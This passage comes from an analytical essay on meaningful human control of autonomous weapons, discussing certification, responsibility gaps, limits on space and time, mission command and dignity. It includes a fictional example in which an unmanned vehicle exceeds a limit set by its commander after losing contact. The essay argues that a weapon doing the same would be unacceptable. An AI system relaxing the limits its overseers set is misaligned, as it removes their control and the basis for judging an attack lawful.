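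However, the three components are stricter than this criticism suggests. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked the training required by the third, and the planners who listed the school in Minab did not meet the second. Horowitz and Scharre can therefore say that they took their standard from good practice and that bad practice fails it. But then long use of a weapon is little evidence that people control it. It is mainly a warning to governments that a standard which outlaws artillery will find no support.

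The second component also makes the standard depend heavily on existing law, since "enough" information means enough to act lawfully. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish a school of thought that treats meaningful human control as a guide to designing and using weapons lawfully from one that treats it as an extra requirement, under which a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be illegal. Their components fit the first school.

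Another dispute is about what people have to control. Article 36 asked for control over each attack, though it allowed one attack to include several targets. Wood considers demands for direct control over each attack a ban in disguise, because they would also rule out systems that shoot down missiles. The UN expert group's 2025 draft text does not settle the question. It uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the older phrase, and Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

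### Approval, design and testing

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, thinks people debating meaningful human control often look for it at the wrong moment. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she compares two mistaken attacks. In the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, planners had days to choose a target that could not move. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller in an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller in the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s did not know this. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors.

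Cummings argues that people exercise the most meaningful control over a strike on a fixed target when they approve the target. The pilot is busy, under stress and mainly concerned with getting the bomb to its release point, so a missile that flies to coordinates can take over that job. When the target is moving, people must decide quickly and often get it wrong, but in 2019 machines were still worse at recognising such targets. She concludes that people should keep that task until a weapon does it better, and that if one ever does, armed forces will be obliged to use it.

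She would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. First, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Second, developers have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, responds properly to unexpected events and resists hacking. She would also end American weapons makers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

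The Black Hawk case supports Cummings's doubts about last-minute human judgement, since trained pilots at the scene still misidentified the helicopters. Belgrade and Minab show the limits of the first layer, because people approved both targets using outdated information. She says responsibility for errors at this stage is at least clear. That was roughly true of Belgrade, but it has not been true of Minab so far.

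The second layer is harder still. A laboratory can test whether a stabiliser keeps a gun within one mil, and a fuze either bursts the shell near an aircraft or doesn't. To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser wrongly flags fewer than a fraction p of civilian vehicles, testers need about

n = 3/p

vehicles in a row without a single error. For one error in 1,000, that is about 3,000 vehicles. If testers want the same assurance separately for snow, dusk, smoke and seven other conditions, they need 30,000. They may also have to start again whenever developers retrain the software, which in Ukraine could be every few weeks.

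Even 30,000 correct answers are evidence only about vehicles like those in the test. Cummings reports results from an image-recognition program that identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their usual positions but failed when they were tipped over or turned, as vehicles often are on a battlefield. She writes that engineers don't know how to predict when such a program will make a mistake. Her examples are old, and newer programs may handle tipped-over buses much better, but a tester can't predict from a higher score alone which unfamiliar picture will cause the next error.

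A certificate also covers every copy of the weapon. If testers miss a fault, thousands of drones will share it, as Sperry's M-7 directors shared a wrong firing table. Pilots make mistakes too, but usually not the same one at the same moment.

Certification still looks better than a nominal human check when the target profile is simple. An operator who has four seconds to stop a Phalanx gun can add little, while engineers can test the gun against many kinds of missile and aircraft in advance. But if a weapon learns in the field, its certificate cannot stay valid, because it is no longer the weapon that passed the tests. Wood excludes such weapons from his defence of autonomy for similar reasons.

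### Not knowing what the weapon will hit

The argument that autonomous weapons are a new problem starts from what the user knows. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) compares two instructions. With a weapon under direct or remote control, a person chooses to attack a particular armoured vehicle, on a particular street corner, at that moment. With an autonomous weapon, the person supplies a description of armoured vehicles, an area and a period. By definition, the user doesn't know exactly which vehicle the weapon will attack, where or when.

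The ICRC adds the moral premise that people can answer for an attack only if their intention is closely connected to what happens. It concludes that autonomy weakens moral responsibility, even if the attack is lawful. We may be able to explain that the weapon struck a vehicle because the vehicle matched its target description, but nobody judged that this particular vehicle ought to be struck at that moment.

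A long flight does not by itself create this gap. The ICRC points out that a cruise missile may take a long time to arrive, but someone has chosen its specific target.

Mines, Phalanx and the Harpy all show some of the same ignorance.

| Weapon | Which target? | Where? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Whoever or whatever sets it off | Known | Unknown, perhaps years later |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Any object with the right speed and heading | Close to the ship | Unknown, while the mode is on |
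| Harpy | Any radar on its list | Anywhere in the search area | Within a few hours |
| Drone that searches by camera | Any object that looks enough like the target | Anywhere in the search area | During the flight |
| JDAM | The place a person chose | Known | Known to within about a minute |

People used weapons without knowing whom they would hit long before artificial intelligence. First World War gunners who shelled crossroads at night knew where and when they were firing, but not whom they would hit. The Harpy and the searching drone add movement. Unlike a mine, which stays in a place that somebody chose, they travel in search of something to attack.

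A precedent does not make a weapon harmless. Anti-personnel mines are a precedent for autonomous weapons, and the ICRC writes that the people who laid them had no control over how long they stayed active, which contributed to their indiscriminate effects and to the ban on them in 1997. The mine is therefore also a precedent for prohibiting some autonomous weapons.

Phalanx suggests that not knowing the individual target in advance can matter very little. Sailors don't need to know which missile will come, as long as almost nothing but a missile can fit the weapon's target profile. The ICRC accepts that weapons of this kind may cause less concern at sea, where there are fewer civilians and the surroundings are simpler.

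The period matters as much as the profile. The ICRC contrasts a flight of ten minutes with a search of two days. Suppose that civilian vehicles which the software would mistake for targets enter the area at random, on average once every T hours. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

If T is five hours, the chance is 3% in ten minutes, 42% in 2.7 hours (within the Harpy's endurance), and practically 100% in two days. Someone who checks the area before launch can therefore largely rely on that check for a ten-minute flight, but it is almost useless by the second day of a long search.

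### Whether responsibility can fall on nobody

The philosopher Robert Sparrow is closely associated with the idea of a "responsibility gap", and the ICRC cites his 2007 article *Killer robots* for it. Horowitz and Scharre describe how such a gap could arise when a weapon that normally operates within the law malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested and launched the weapon, but none of them chose that target. The weapon can't bear responsibility because it isn't a moral agent, so perhaps nobody is responsible.

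Wood replies that losing control of an outcome is different from losing control of a weapon. If he fired a gun blindly into the air, he would not control where each bullet landed, but he would still be responsible for firing it. A commander who sends a weapon to a building site knowing that it mistakes bulldozers for tanks is likewise to blame for what it does there.

This covers recklessness but not every case. Suppose the commander relied on a certificate, the certifiers relied on thorough tests, and the weapon then misread something that nobody had thought to test. Each of them may have acted reasonably. An army could hold the commander responsible anyway, and the ICRC agrees that the law can partly solve the problem by assigning responsibility to whoever activates the weapon. But the ICRC doubts whether a court could convict a person who did not know or intend what the weapon would do.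 Punishing that person could also be unfair, as Hawley thought the Patriot officer's reprimand was.

That officer was in the chain of command. The captain of the Vincennes had himself given the order to fire, yet the official inquiry declined to blame him. Having a person in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for a mistake. Autonomy makes it more likely that no one will, because it removes the last person who would have judged the target, who is often the person investigators look at first.

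### Limits on space, time, targets and means

In an article on the ICRC's law blog, adapted from his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre proposes a way to decide how much a person must know about an attack. He starts from the rule that people, not weapons, must comply with the law of war. A person therefore has to judge whether an attack is lawful and needs enough information to do so. That judgement is meaningful only if the weapon's autonomy is limited in space, time, possible targets and means of attack. Otherwise the weapon could act in circumstances the person never considered.

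On this view a person doesn't have to approve every target. The Geneva Conventions define an attack as "acts of violence", in the plural, so one attack can include many strikes. But a 1987 ICRC commentary describes an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. A commander can't approve a war, or a search lasting several months, as a single attack. Scharre admits that there is a lot of room for interpretation between one strike and a month of strikes.

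His limits give a direct comparison between a JDAM and a drone that spends an hour searching a square 5 km on each side.

| Limit | JDAM dropped from 5,000 m | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Usually within 30 m of the aim point | 25 square kilometres |
| Time | About half a minute | One hour |
| Targets | Whatever is at the coordinates | Anything that the software accepts as a match |
| Means | A bomb of 500 to 2,000 pounds | One small explosive charge |

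Multiplying area by time gives a rough idea of how much the person launching the weapon has to foresee. The figure for the drone is about a million times that for the bomb. This overstates the difference because it ignores the reach of the bomb's blast. In the last row the drone is clearly safer, since it would usually do less damage around the target if both weapons hit their intended targets.

Tighter limits on a weapon's use can help more than better software. In the earlier example of a road with 20 civilian trucks and no military vehicle, a stricter software threshold cut the chance of hitting a truck from 64% to 18%. If planners instead keep the original software and choose an hour when only two trucks are on the road, the chance falls to about 10%.

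Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Commanders could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it in the fields only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. Wood argues that they would then control the weapon through the rules they set, even though nobody could intervene after launch. The same is true, he says, of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building and has to consider beforehand who might be inside.

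But the grenade lands within seconds, and the soldier can see the building. Limits on a searching weapon work only if the people who set them know what will be inside them throughout the flight. If refugees start driving tractors along the road at night, the rule about farmers no longer protects anyone. False satellite signals can also move the limits, because a drone uses its own calculated position to stay inside its square, and these signals can shift that position by hundreds of metres or more.

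In terms of risk to civilians, the difference between the drone and the JDAM looks like one of degree rather than kind, though a very large one, because each of Scharre's limits can be tightened gradually. If the drone may search only a circle 30 m in radius for half a minute, and the operator has just seen a single tank there, its choice of target is hardly wider than the JDAM's.

The drone and the JDAM differ in kind in how they divide tasks between people and machines. A JDAM never identifies a target, however large its error. In a planned JDAM attack, people identify the target, but if several objects in the drone's area could match the description, the software has to choose among them. This matters little in the small circle with one tank and a great deal in a square full of traffic, so a government could reasonably allow the drone in the first case and forbid it in the second.

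### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "control" altogether. They argue that control implies a person who follows what a machine is doing and can step in. Relying on such a person gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and it fails when an enemy cuts the radio link. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate under "mission command", a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of the mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it.

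Their example is a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital:

1. The vehicle's computer offers three routes, and the commander chooses one with some cover.
2. The commander orders the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time.
3. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%.
4. The message asking for guidance does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway.
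5. The commander hears about it later and approves.

Exceeding the limit makes sense in this story, because the soldier might have died if the machine had kept to it. The equivalent in an attack would be a drone that loses its link and leaves its search area to look for tanks elsewhere, because the commander wanted tanks destroyed. The judgement that the attack was lawful would then no longer hold. Mission command therefore seems acceptable for weapons only if the machine can't relax the limits on its own, but then it resembles the control through limits set in advance that Scharre and Wood describe.

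Mission command also depends on subordinates who understand what the commander means. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines and that shared understanding applies only in part. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 meant only to prepare them, but the computer fired. A human crew that knew why the launchers were on standby might have asked before firing.

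The paper denies that there is a responsibility gap, because the use of a weapon always follows from a chain of human decisions. This shows that people are involved, but not that any of them is to blame, or how much. The proposal is more useful as a description of what commanders would have to practise. Hepworth and colleagues want them to train with the machines and learn the machines' limitations, much as Hawley wanted Patriot crews to learn when their system fails.

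Wood makes a related distinction between systems that extend a person's will and systems that people hand their will over to. A commander who decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a suitable weapon has made the decision, even though nobody supervises the strikes. An officer who approves whatever targets a computer recommends has hardly decided anything. On this view, software that proposes targets can weaken control more than an autonomous weapon does. Reports that some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the Minab attack are consistent with that worry. But the distinction depends on how people behave, and a commander can also send out an autonomous weapon without much thought because a manual lists it as safe.

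### The objection from dignity

Some critics would object even to an autonomous weapon that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly, never harmed a civilian and always stayed within its limits. According to the ICRC, they argue that how a person dies matters as well as whether he dies, and that a human being should consider and make the decision to kill someone. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, said that such weapons would reduce people to "zeros and ones".

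Better sensors or tighter limits would not answer this objection, because it is about the process, not the result. McFarland writes that such arguments, if persuasive, may justify a minimum level of human involvement for its own sake, but should not be confused with the question of who controls the weapon.

A survey of the American public and of staff at the Dutch defence ministry suggests that many people feel this way, though it does not show that they are right. One of their main objections to autonomous weapons was a lack of respect for human dignity, even when the results were the same as with a human-operated drone.

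Earlier weapons make the dignity objection harder to apply. The gunners who shelled crossroads at night gave no thought to the individuals they killed, and neither does anyone who lays a mine. If dignity requires a person to consider each victim, much of twentieth-century warfare violated it. A defender of the objection could accept that conclusion, or could reply that the artillery crew at least intended to fire on a particular place at a particular moment, while an autonomous weapon sorts people into targets and non-targets by itself.

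The best argument that autonomous weapons are a new control problem is probably about mercy. A soldier with an enemy in his sights may decide not to shoot, even though the law would allow it. The ICRC notes that an autonomous weapon will attack whenever a target's signature matches its programming. Designers could add a rule against attacking soldiers who raise their hands, but they can hardly list in advance every reason a person might have for holding fire.

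Supporters of autonomous weapons respond that these weapons could be more precise and so kill fewer civilians. If that is true, refusing to use them would mean more civilian deaths, and those civilians have a claim to dignity too. The ICRC answers that evidence for fewer deaths is lacking and that any reduction would vary from case to case, whereas the loss of dignity would occur every time.

The objection is weak when applied to Phalanx firing at a missile, and strongest when applied to weapons that search for people. A drone that searches for tanks and attacks them falls between the two, because its software recognises a vehicle but the attack also kills the crew inside.
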